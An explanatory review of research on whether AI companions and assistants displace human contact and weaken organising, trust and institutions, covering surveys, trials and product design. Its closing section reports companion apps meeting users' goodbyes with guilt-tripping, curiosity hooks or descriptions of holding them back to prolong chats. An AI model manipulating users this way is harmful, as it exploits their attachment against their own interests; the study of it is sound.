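# Effects of AI companionship on human social ties and collective institutions

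## AI companions, social ties and institutions: the terms and the argument

An AI companion is an AI system that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its makers built it for that purpose. Chatbots that keep people company have existed for decades, but large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, made them much better at imitating human conversation. A sizeable minority in the United States and Britain now turn to them for comfort or personal advice. Psychologists have mostly asked how this affects the users. A wider question is whether people who take their troubles and requests to a machine see less of one another. If they do, can people with less contact still organise at work, make demands on government and trust courts and parliaments?

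### Companions and assistants

Some companies sell companionship outright. On Replika, Character.AI, Nomi or the Chinese app Xiaoice, a user picks or designs a character and can talk to it at any hour. According to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, fees of $10 to $20 a month typically buy more control over the character's looks, traits and voice, and Replika charges extra for some relationship labels, such as partner or spouse. More than half a billion people have downloaded these products. By the firms' own figures, tens of millions of people use them in a given month, so most people who downloaded one do not use it regularly.

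A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which people use mainly for practical tasks and sometimes for company. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* noted that the companies behind these assistants do not design them as companions and describe such use as rare. But far more people use assistants than companion apps. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reported that 44% of US adults used ChatGPT and 3% used Character.ai in February 2026. Even among adults under 30, the shares were 61% and 7%. Most emotional use of AI therefore probably involves products that are not marketed as friends. British data are consistent with this. GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support* reported that 5% used bots built as friends or romantic partners, though its wording does not make clear whether that means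 5% of everyone or 5% of those who use AI emotionally.

### How many people use AI for company

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship depend heavily on what the survey asks. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for Pew, an American polling organisation, and listed "emotional support or advice" and "companionship" as separate purposes. Pew Research Center (2026) reported that 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, compared with 42% who used them to search for information. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) used a broader measure of social and emotional interaction, which included confiding in a chatbot, asking its advice on important life issues and rehearsing romantic situations with it, and put the share at 27% of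 adult internet users. In Britain, researchers for the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, asked 2,028 people whether they had used AI for any emotional purpose in the past year.

Surveys of young people differ even more in what they ask. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, asked 1,060 American teenagers about "digital friends or characters" and told them that ChatGPT counted if they used it that way. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and asked those who use AI whether they discuss feelings or personal problems with it. Comparing each survey's broad measure with a narrower one shows a pattern.

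| Survey | People | Broad measure | Narrower measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults | 10% use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 4% use them for companionship |
| Elon University | US adult internet users | 27% have social or emotional interactions with AI | about 9% consider the bot a friend |
| AI Security Institute | People in the UK | 33% used AI for emotional purposes in the past year | 4% do so daily |
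| Robb and Mann | US teenagers, 13 to 17 | 72% have ever used an AI companion | 9% use one as a friend, 8% for romance or flirting |
| Common Sense Media | AI users aged 9 to 17 | 37% discuss feelings or problems with AI | about 9% do so and sometimes feel it understands them better than most people |
| Axios | US and UK, 18 to 34 | nearly 80% have some experience of AI companionship | under 10% of those aged 25 to 34 feel a bond |

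The broad measures run from 10% to nearly 80%, while the narrower ones all fall between 4% and 10%. The narrower measures are only loosely comparable, since daily use, calling a bot a friend and feeling attached to it are different things, but they do suggest that headline figures such as 72% mostly count people who tried something once or use it lightly. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), the press release for Robb and Mann's survey, called companion use mainstream teen behaviour. Robb and Mann themselves concluded that most teenagers treat the systems pragmatically, with 46% regarding them as a tool or program. Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, reported lower numbers from a separate Pew survey of teenagers, 16% of whom used AI for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

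Use may well be growing. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts described British users as increasingly turning to AI for personal support and companionship. Use also varies by age, with 20% of Americans under 30 using chatbots for emotional support, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over.

The typical young user of AI companions also spends time with friends. Four in five of the teenage companion users in Robb and Mann's survey spent more time with friends than with AI, and 6% spent more time with AI. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) summarises a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% used AI as a companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. However, a third of the American teenage users had at some point taken something important or serious to an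 AI companion instead of a person, half of them only once or twice.

Brookings' *Should you have an AI companion?* (2025) incorrectly reported that about 31% of teenagers find AI companions more satisfying to deal with than human beings. In Robb and Mann's data, 10% rated conversations with AI companions more satisfying than those with real-life friends, another 21% rated them about the same, and two thirds rated them less satisfying. The question went to all the teenagers surveyed, including the 28% who had never used a companion.

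When users do become attached to an AI companion, the attachment can be strong. When Character.AI went down on 10 June 2025, researchers at the AI Security Institute found that hourly posts on a Reddit forum for its users rose to more than 30 times the usual number. Many posters described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. People who post during an outage are not a representative sample of users, so this is evidence that such dependence exists, but not of how common it is.

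Companionship looks like an even smaller part of AI use when measured by messages instead of people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, compared with 28.8% for practical guidance, 24.4% for information-seeking and 23.9% for writing. The two kinds of figure are compatible because someone who sends a hundred messages a month, two of them about a quarrel with a brother, counts as a person who uses AI for support even though only 2% of their messages are about relationships. The analysis also covers only ChatGPT, so it leaves out apps designed specifically for companionship.

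The other 98% may matter more for social life than the 2%. A person who asks ChatGPT how to word a complaint, fix a tap or read a payslip might once have asked a neighbour or a colleague. Social displacement means that people give time or take requests for help to a technology instead of to other people, which can happen even if they don't think of the technology as a friend.

### Ties, trust and institutions

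Sociologists classify relationships, or ties, by their strength. Mark Granovetter's *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973) defines strength as a combination of time spent together, emotional intensity, mutual confiding and the favours two people do each other. A close relationship, such as with a sister who would readily lend money, is a strong tie, and an acquaintance, such as a colleague from another department with whom one occasionally chats, is a weak one. AI companions compete most obviously with strong ties. AI assistants may compete more with weak ones, since acquaintances often talk only because one of them has a small practical question.

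Social capital is the network of ties between people and the habits of trust and mutual help that go with it. A street where neighbours hold each other's spare keys has more of it than one where nobody knows who lives next door. There are two kinds of trust to distinguish, because a person can easily have one without the other. Generalised trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be relied on. A student acts on it when she asks a stranger in a café to watch her laptop. Institutional trust is confidence that bodies such as courts, parliaments, unions and the press do their jobs.

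An institution is a lasting set of shared rules and roles, and an organisation is a body that works by such rules. The economist Douglass North compared institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to the teams. Elections and collective bargaining, in which workers negotiate pay and conditions as a group, are institutions, while political parties and unions are organisations. The distinction matters because a union can continue to exist long after most workers have stopped bargaining through it.

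Institutions of this sort have to overcome the collective action problem, in which everyone gains if enough people act but each person is tempted to leave the effort to others. Suppose twenty tenants share a building with a broken boiler, and a letter to the landlord will work if at least twelve of them sign. Heating is worth £300 to each tenant, and signing costs each signatory £20 in time and the landlord's goodwill. A tenant's signature changes the result only if exactly eleven others sign. If p is the chance of that, and she considers only her own gain, signing is worth 300p − 20 pounds to her, which is positive only when p exceeds one in fifteen. If she thinks the chance is lower than that, she doesn't sign, and if enough of her neighbours reason the same way, the boiler stays broken.

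Real tenants often do sign, partly because someone they know knocks on the door. Many will join once they see that others have. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person joins in. One tenant may sign after five others have, while a more nervous one waits for fifteen. If the letter fails, the tenants may still have leverage, meaning the loss or disruption a group can cause by withdrawing its work, money or cooperation. Twenty households that withhold rent together put pressure on a landlord, while one household alone mainly risks eviction. Political voice means the ways citizens make demands on government: voting, contacting officials, organising and protesting. Each of these involves some version of the boiler problem.

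### Contact was falling before ChatGPT

The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the best-known account of decline in *Bowling Alone* (2000). He gathered evidence that in the last third of the twentieth century Americans left clubs, unions, parent-teacher associations and local political work, and entertained friends at home less often. The title comes from one of his smaller examples. Between 1980 and 1993 the number of Americans who bowled rose by about 10%, while bowling in leagues, where a regular group met every week and talked between turns, fell by about 40%. Putnam attributed perhaps half of the overall decline to less active generations replacing an unusually civic one, and smaller shares to television, pressures of work and money, and suburban sprawl.

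Other scholars have disputed how widely the thesis applies. The sociologist Claude Fischer, in *Still Connected* (2011), reviewed four decades of surveys and concluded that Americans' close relationships with family and friends had changed rather little since 1970. Both accounts can be largely right, because people can keep their closest friends while membership of organisations collapses. If so, the losses were mostly in weaker ties and organised contact, which collective action depends on most.

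Time-use surveys, in which people record how they spent a day, show a later decline in time spent with other people. The US Surgeon General's advisory *Our Epidemic of Loneliness and Isolation* (2023) reported that the average American spent 285 minutes a day alone in 2003, 309 in 2019 and 333 in 2020. Time with friends in person fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020. The pandemic made the changes in 2020 larger, but the rise in time alone up to 2019 came before both the pandemic and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

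The evidence on loneliness, the feeling of having less company than one wants, is thinner than the evidence on time spent alone. A survey published by Meta and Gallup in 2023 found that 24% of people across 142 countries were very or fairly lonely, with young adults the loneliest group (Space Daily, *A survey across 142 countries found that about almost a quarter of*, 2026). The survey measured loneliness at one moment, so it cannot show whether loneliness was rising. The older record does make the effects of AI harder to isolate, because if contact keeps falling, some of the fall would probably have happened without AI.

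### The argument in three links

The worry about AI and institutions joins three separate claims:

1. AI use reduces contact between people.
2. Less contact weakens organising, political voice and trust.
3. Weaker institutions leave people with less influence as AI takes over more of the work.

Zhao and colleagues, who ran an experiment in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks, described two ways the first claim could be true. AI can replace the person someone would have asked, or it can take over a task that would also have brought people together. They noted that AI could also do the opposite, by saving time that people then spend with each other. Public opinion leans toward the pessimistic view. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, reported that 69% of US adults expect AI to weaken bonds between people. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help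 or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) found that more Americans think chatbots hurt lonely, depressed or stressed users than think they help. But when Gottfried and colleagues asked people about their own lives, few thought chatbots had affected their relationships either way. Neither result settles the question, because people are poor at judging which conversations they would have had without AI.

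Hardly anyone defends all three links. Zhao and colleagues argue for the first and make no claim about unions or elections. Putnam's work supports the second and predates ChatGPT by about two decades. The third link's main defenders write about gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Their argument does not depend on the first two links, because workers whom AI has replaced lose the power to strike even if they keep their friends. The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that AI damages institutions directly.

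So the links can fail separately. The third claim could be true even if AI left friendships untouched. The full chain needs every link, and effects tend to shrink as they pass along it. A small drop in contact that causes a small drop in organising would ordinarily have very little visible effect on wages or elections. Thresholds are the main reason to doubt that the effect would stay small. In the building with the broken boiler, for example, a drop from twelve signatures to eleven leaves every tenant without heating.

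## Whether AI use reduces contact between people

Most studies of AI and social life measure loneliness, which is only loosely related to contact. A person comforted by a chatbot can feel less lonely while seeing fewer people, and people can feel lonely despite meeting others all day. The argument about institutions depends on contact, so the most useful studies are the few that asked participants how many people they met or how long they spent with them.

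### What the rival hypotheses predict

The displacement hypothesis, that AI takes the place of contact with people, resembles an argument that sociologists and psychologists made about the early internet. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) proposes that AI companions may also displace care for friends. People want to look after others, and a user who spends the evening reassuring a companion that acts hurt may have less care left for them. De Freitas offers this as a prediction for others to test.

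The freed-time hypothesis predicts that AI use increases contact between people, because it saves users time that they could spend with others. Chatbots might also increase contact by letting people who find conversation frightening rehearse it, or by offering support that gives them enough confidence to approach others. De Freitas notes that 18% of the teenagers in Robb and Mann's survey practised social interaction with AI companions.

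Isolated people may also turn to AI because they are isolated. Psychologists call this social compensation, and *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* contrasts it with social enhancement, in which people who already have many friends benefit most. Compensation makes surveys harder to interpret, because if lonely people seek out chatbots, chatbot users will be lonelier than average even if the chatbots have no effect on them.

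Experiments can separate these possibilities. If researchers take AI away from regular users, contact with other people should rise if AI was displacing it. If AI was instead freeing up time for contact, contact should fall and working hours should lengthen. If researchers give a chatbot to people who didn't have one, contact should fall if the chatbot displaces it and rise if the chatbot gives them practice for it.

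### Taking AI away from people who use it

The best evidence on general-purpose assistants comes from the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who adapted a design from studies that paid people to leave Facebook. Between May and July 2026 they enrolled 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. About half, chosen at random, gave up AI assistants for 14 days. The rest gave them up for one day, so that both groups had agreed to abstain. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

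Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks than in the one-day group. This is a very small difference. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would take someone from being lonelier than 50 people in 100 to being lonelier than about 46. The estimate is also imprecise, since its p-value of 0.028 implies a plausible range from roughly 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations.

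The two-week group's in-person interaction rose by 0.18 standard deviations relative to the other group, and the number of people they reported dealing with each day rose by 0.15. Time spent socialising rose by 0.13, which could be chance (p = 0.077), although the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. The paper's abstract lists time spent socialising among the significant increases, but only the widening of the gap was significant, not the average difference.

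These results fit the displacement explanation better than the freed-time explanation. If AI use freed time for socialising, people who lost access to it would have worked longer and socialised less, but working hours barely differed between the groups and socialising did not fall. However, Zhao and colleagues recorded hours but not output, so some participants may have postponed work until the two weeks were over.

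In the final survey, people in the two-week group described in their own words how their social lives had changed. About 42% of the comments described little or no change, nearly as many described an improvement, and 9% described worse or mixed interactions. In 7.7% of comments (about 20 of the 263 people who completed the survey), people described turning to others for help or company they would have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. In slightly more comments, 9.2%, people credited free time or fewer distractions from spending less time on a device. Giving up almost any absorbing technology might bring that benefit, so the whole change can't be attributed to people asking each other for help.

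There are several other reasons for caution:

- All the social outcomes were self-reported, and everyone knew which group they were in. Someone paid to give up AI for two weeks may expect to become more sociable and answer accordingly.
- The participants were volunteers willing to abstain for $40 a week. People who depend heavily on AI may have declined.
- Complying earned the two-week group $80 and the one-day group $5.71, which may help explain why 14% of the first and 26% of the second failed to complete the final survey. Reweighting the data to allow for this gave similar estimates.
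- The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect effects of 0.3 or more. When a study finds a much smaller effect than it was built to detect, the estimate that reaches statistical significance tends to be too large.

Two further results are hard to interpret. The effect of stopping on loneliness did not depend on the amount of daily use, although the heaviest users should have benefited most if AI use was displacing contact with people. Loneliness did fall more among people who had held their accounts longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years, which is plausible, but early adopters also differ from later ones in other ways.

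The other puzzle is that the difference in loneliness persisted, at 0.16 standard deviations, two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again. The two-week group reported using it less than the others did, but the ChatGPT usage records that some participants shared showed no reliable difference. Perhaps people who had started phoning friends with their questions kept doing so, or perhaps those who had committed to two weeks without AI kept giving the answers they thought fitted the experience.

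I would still give this experiment more weight than any other study of the first link, because the researchers randomly chose who would give up AI, and they asked about contact as well as feelings.

### Giving people a chatbot

Zhao and colleagues' participants mostly used AI for work. Researchers studying companionship have instead usually given a chatbot to people with little or no experience of companion apps.

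*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports the largest such trial with a measure of contact. The researchers had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any topic. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. But the trial had no comparison group without ChatGPT, and the researchers acknowledged that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

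Within the trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and socialised less at the end, even after adjusting for how lonely and sociable they were at the start. ChatGPT may have displaced time with other people, but participants chose how long to talk, so something else could explain the link. For example, someone whose friends were away that month would have had more time for ChatGPT and fewer people to see. The links were also small, with coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4) and −0.05 for socialising (on a scale from 0 to 5). Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, so it could have displaced little other activity.

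The randomly assigned features had modest effects. People who used a voice were slightly less lonely than those who typed, and people given personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. Neither voice made a statistically clear difference to how much people socialised overall. These comparisons are harder to interpret because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent with the chatbot, which was affected by the type of chatbot people used.

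*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a comparison group that did not use a chatbot, which Fang and colleagues' study lacked. The researchers assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a questionnaire about friendships, family and belonging) or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

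This null result rules out a large effect, but not a small one. With groups of 78 and 77 people, a simple comparison reliably detects only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is over four times the change in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found. The researchers also asked participants to judge the effect on their social interactions instead of counting those interactions. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to believe it had helped their relationships, but their social health scores showed no such link.

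The groups differed in one respect. After one and two weeks, the Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5 among the word-game players. By day 21 the difference had disappeared. The early difference could mean that chatting made people keener to see others, as supporters of the practice hypothesis might argue, or equally that the chatbot left them wanting something it didn't provide. Replika was not especially habit-forming either. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of its users who answered a follow-up survey said they had continued with it, compared with 62% of the word-game players.

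Experiments that Petrova (2026) described in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* suggest the opposite. Chatbots that imitated emotional intelligence improved participants' well-being but reduced their desire for offline relationships. Participants in one experiment only imagined the situation, so it measured what people expect to want rather than what they do after months with a companion.

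A chatbot may also help less than the human contact it could replace. Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text another new student, text a chatbot, or write a brief journal entry every day for two weeks. Li designed the chatbot to give the consistent support that relationship research recommends. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reported a drop of around 9%.

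The comparison was not quite even. De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly face to face beforehand, and it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. New students are also unusually open to making friends, and a fellow student can introduce them to others. People in general have this last advantage, though, and it matters for organising as well as for loneliness. The experiment doesn't establish that anyone texts a chatbot instead of a fellow student, because the researchers decided who texted whom.

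### Following companion users for a year

Trials lasting a few weeks can't show the effects of using a companion for years. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. At the second survey, people spent less time with others in person if they used chatbots more intensively, used them more for companionship or confided in them more. People who spent less time with others in person had lower well-being.

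The researchers interpret this as a path in which chatbot use reduces contact with people, and less contact lowers well-being. For intensity of use, the first step was −0.17 and the second about 0.14, in standard deviations, and multiplying them gives an indirect effect of about −0.02. The first step is the one that matters for institutions, and it is modest, since a correlation of that size would account for about 3% of the variation in time spent with others.

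The study by Zhang and colleagues can't show whether chatbot use reduced people's time with others or whether having little company led them to use chatbots more. Suppose one man moved to a new town in January, knows nobody there by December, and talks to Character.AI every night. Another became absorbed in Character.AI in January and gradually stopped seeing his friends. In December both report heavy chatbot use and little time with people. A question in January about time spent with people would tell them apart, but the researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey. They measured chatbot use and well-being in both surveys, so they could account for where people started on those, but they couldn't observe whether anyone's contact with others had fallen.

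Dropout adds to the difficulty. About 63% of participants did not return, mostly because they had left Prolific, the website the researchers used to recruit them. Intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they had measured, but the correction can't account for unmeasured ones. For example, one person might have dropped out because he had made friends and lost interest in online surveys, and another because he now spent every evening with a chatbot.

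The same data make it doubtful that companion use generally keeps deepening. Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Those who had used them intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them a year later, and to be using them for companionship.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. Because they asked the same questions repeatedly, they could say more about whether chatbot use came before loneliness or after it. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reported that 979 people completed all four surveys, which were four months apart. In any one survey, 26% to 30% of participants had recently used chatbots for social purposes, including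 advice on life decisions as well as company.

The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they asked a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated four months after that. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected still turned to chatbots, but using chatbots did not significantly reduce their sense of connection.

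The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. The order of events doesn't prove cause. Folk and Dunn found that major life events, such as a break-up or a move, did not explain the pattern, but a slower change, such as worsening depression, could increase chatbot use first and isolation later. They describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. Dunn was somewhat bolder in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, calling the path from AI to loneliness the more surprising and important half of the result. Neither measure counts contact between people, so the study is only indirect evidence on whether AI use reduces it.

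### Who gains and who loses

Averages can hide opposite effects on different people. If a shy student practises with a chatbot and then joins a club, while a widower stops going to his, their average contact with other people may not change. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, is the most detailed attempt to distinguish groups of users. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom shared their chat histories.

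People with fewer close friends and relatives were somewhat more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the app, and they disclosed more to it. People who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being than those who used it mainly for other reasons, such as entertainment. This gap was wider among people who used the app intensively or confided in it a great deal. Neither intensive use nor heavy disclosure was linked to a significantly wider gap when the researchers instead classified users by how they described their relationship with the chatbot. The choice of measure matters a lot because 12% named companionship as their main purpose, while 51% described the relationship in words such as "friend" or "partner".

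If AI companions made up for missing friends, the gap in well-being between people with small and large social networks should be narrower among people who use AI for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this. Their estimate was close to zero, although its range of uncertainty includes a modest benefit.

They also found that a large social network was associated with a smaller gain in well-being among people who used chatbots intensively, for any purpose, than among light users. The researchers suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits of friendship. But intensive use was associated with higher well-being overall, and this association was stronger for people with smaller networks (about 0.36 at one standard deviation below the average network size, compared with 0.14 at one standard deviation above it). The result could therefore also mean that chatbots help people with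 the least company most. A survey taken at a single point in time can't show which interpretation is correct.

The study also can't show change over time, because the researchers compared different people at one time. Stanford (2026) announced that users with limited social networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots", but the researchers did not observe anyone becoming lonelier.

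Other studies disagree about whether lonely people are at greater risk. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large survey of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the very lonely. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 31 Replika users with poorer mental health, greater loneliness or lower self-esteem reported no larger social effects than the other 47, though a difference could easily go undetected in groups that small. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, concluded that some patterns of use are associated with greater social confidence and others with a risk of further isolation.

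Feeling close to an AI does not seem to reduce overall loneliness much. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds felt more care and belonging from the relationship, but overall loneliness differed only slightly between groups. This survey, too, was taken at a single point in time, and lonely people may have formed the closest bonds, which would mask any relief they got.

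### Why relief and loneliness can both be real

Experiments offer fairly convincing evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness in the short term. De Freitas (2024) reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. De Freitas's later review adds that the person was a stranger, that the companion did better than YouTube or a journal, and that people felt better mainly because they felt heard. Over a week of daily use, the relief returned each time but did not build up. Longer trials have found less benefit. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials with 3,532 people, which Zhao and colleagues cite as showing limited evidence of changes in psychological well-being.

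Findings appear to conflict partly because researchers compare AI use with different things. A woman who lives alone might talk to an AI companion every evening, when she would otherwise have watched television six nights a week and called a friend on the seventh. If researchers measure her mood before and after each chat, they will record an improvement on all seven evenings. The chats do comfort her, but these measurements don't show that the friend hears from her less and after a year may have stopped calling.

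Relieving loneliness could itself reduce contact between people, because loneliness is unpleasant and that is one reason people seek company. A companion that removes the feeling might also remove this motive, in which case the products that comfort people best would reduce contact most. Fang and colleagues' participants became both less lonely and less sociable, as this explanation would predict, but the trial had no comparison group and so can't support it. By contrast, Guingrich and Graziano's Replika users wanted company more for the first two weeks.

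The evidence that AI use displaces human contact is better for assistants than for companions, contrary to the assumption in most public discussion. One randomised experiment, not yet repeated, suggests that regular ChatGPT users see slightly more people when they stop using it. Surveys link companion use to less contact, but they can't rule out that isolated people use companions more. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, similarly concludes that researchers have documented displacement in some subgroups but have not measured it as a causal effect across a population.

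Any such effect would probably be small when averaged over all adults. Suppose a quarter of adults used AI as much as Zhao and colleagues' participants, and that this reduced each user's in-person interaction by 0.18 standard deviations. Average interaction across all adults would fall by less than 0.05 standard deviations. This estimate could be too low, because the experiment changed one person's habits at a time while everyone around them carried on as before. When a man asks ChatGPT instead of his neighbour, the neighbour loses a conversation too, and if she has also started asking ChatGPT, neither has much reason to visit the other.

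### Civic outcomes

None of these studies reported whether participants voted, volunteered, joined a union or other organisation, or trusted strangers and public bodies. Zhao and colleagues asked about social support, social interaction and work. Their main results also don't separate close friends from acquaintances, so they can't show whether AI displaces the weak ties through which people often hear about meetings or petitions.

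The closest measures are of belonging. Guingrich and Graziano's social health questionnaire included the statement "I feel I belong in my community", and the overall score did not change. Zhang and colleagues' year-long study included a similar item in a six-item well-being score. The average answer to that item was lower in the second survey, but many participants had dropped out and there were no non-users for comparison, so the fall is not reliable evidence about companions. The only result here about attachment to an organisation comes from a six-week trial, described by De Freitas, in which students given a wellness companion felt more connected to their university than students given nothing.

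In a passage headed "From bowling alone to chatting alone", Zhang and colleagues argue that a widespread shift towards AI companions could weaken the relationships and participation that sustain social capital. They present this as a possible implication of their findings and collected no data on it.

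## How product design and law steer users toward or away from other people

How a chatbot replies probably influences whether people who confide in it see less of their friends. If a man writes that he has quarrelled with his sister, the chatbot might suggest phoning her, or it might offer an hour of sympathy and invite him to come back tomorrow. Companies influence which reply he gets through how they train and design the product, and lawmakers have begun to restrict their choices. The evidence on how AI use affects contact with other people is only indirect, because researchers have studied how products respond and what keeps people using them but have not followed users to see whom they meet.

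### Why a companion can be easier than a friend

Demanuele and Arai, two policy researchers at the University of Toronto, describe companion bots in *AI companions* as "constantly available, never oppositional, and with no emotional demands of their own". A friend may be asleep at two in the morning, take the other side in a family argument, or want help moving house, so the companion is easier to turn to. Demanuele and Arai argue, without offering data, that people who rely on a companion could lose practice at compromise and disagreement, which would make other people seem harder work and so make the companion even more attractive.

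Friends ask each other for favours, such as help with moving, and these exchanges help strengthen the friendship. Someone who owes a neighbour a favour also has a reason to visit. An AI companion gives advice and comfort without creating any such debt. But its constant availability matters most to people who have nobody to call, and a companion that talks to someone who would otherwise lie awake alone is not replacing another person's company.

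An AI companion's memory strengthens the user's attachment to it. In *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接*, a 2026 article in China's Legal Daily (法治日报), Ma Yufei lists three features that set companions apart: a designed personality, replies fitted to the user's mood, and a growing store of the user's preferences, secrets and emotional weak points. After a year, the companion knows much that a new acquaintance would still have to learn. But a company could use the same memory to steer users back toward other people, for instance by reminding a user of his sister's birthday.

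Whether a company designs its app to steer users toward or away from other people depends partly on how it earns money. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, point out that companion apps rely on advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which bring in more when people keep using the app. The incentive to prolong each chat is stronger with advertising than with subscriptions. An app that shows advertisements earns more from a three-hour chat than from a ten-minute one, while a subscriber pays the same for either and the longer chat costs the company more to run. A subscription business therefore mainly needs people to renew.

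Profit is only one of the causes that Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*. They trace possible paths from the causes of a trait, through the trait itself, to the harm it might do. They analyse four traits in detail:

- The relationship has no natural end, whereas human friendships often fade when someone moves or changes jobs.
- The company can withdraw the product, leaving attached users bereft.
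- The companion acts as though it fears abandonment, which the researchers call high attachment anxiety.
- Users come to feel protective of it.

Some of the causes are commercial, such as tuning a system to maximise engagement, as the developers of Xiaoice did. Others would also affect a nonprofit app. Training data contains many portrayals of clingy and jealous lovers, and designers want characters to be believable. A system may also give people what they want now rather than what they would want on reflection, like someone who gives a cigarette to a smoker trying to quit.

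Knox and colleagues include worse relationships with other people and a smaller human share of social influence among the possible harms. They present every path to harm as a hypothesis for others to test. Their definition of harm is still useful because it compares having a companion both with having none and with having a more responsibly designed one. An app that comforts a lonely man but responds jealously when he mentions friends might leave him better off than he was before, but worse off than he would be with a version the company could have built.

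### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied the moment when a user tries to leave a chatbot conversation. They first checked whether people say goodbye. Across three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and farewells were more common in longer conversations.

They then tested how six of the most-downloaded companion apps responded to 1,200 farewells. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the app before saying it had to go. In 37% of cases, the app replied with one of six tactics to prolong the chat. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), while others appealed to curiosity, such as by offering to show a selfie. In some, the character described physically holding the user back.

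Since a model wrote the users' messages, the 37% measures how often the apps use these tactics when a user says goodbye, not how often real people encounter them. If people on these apps said goodbye as often as in the three earlier datasets, about 4% to 9% of conversations would include one of these tactics. The share would be higher among heavy users, who say goodbye more often.

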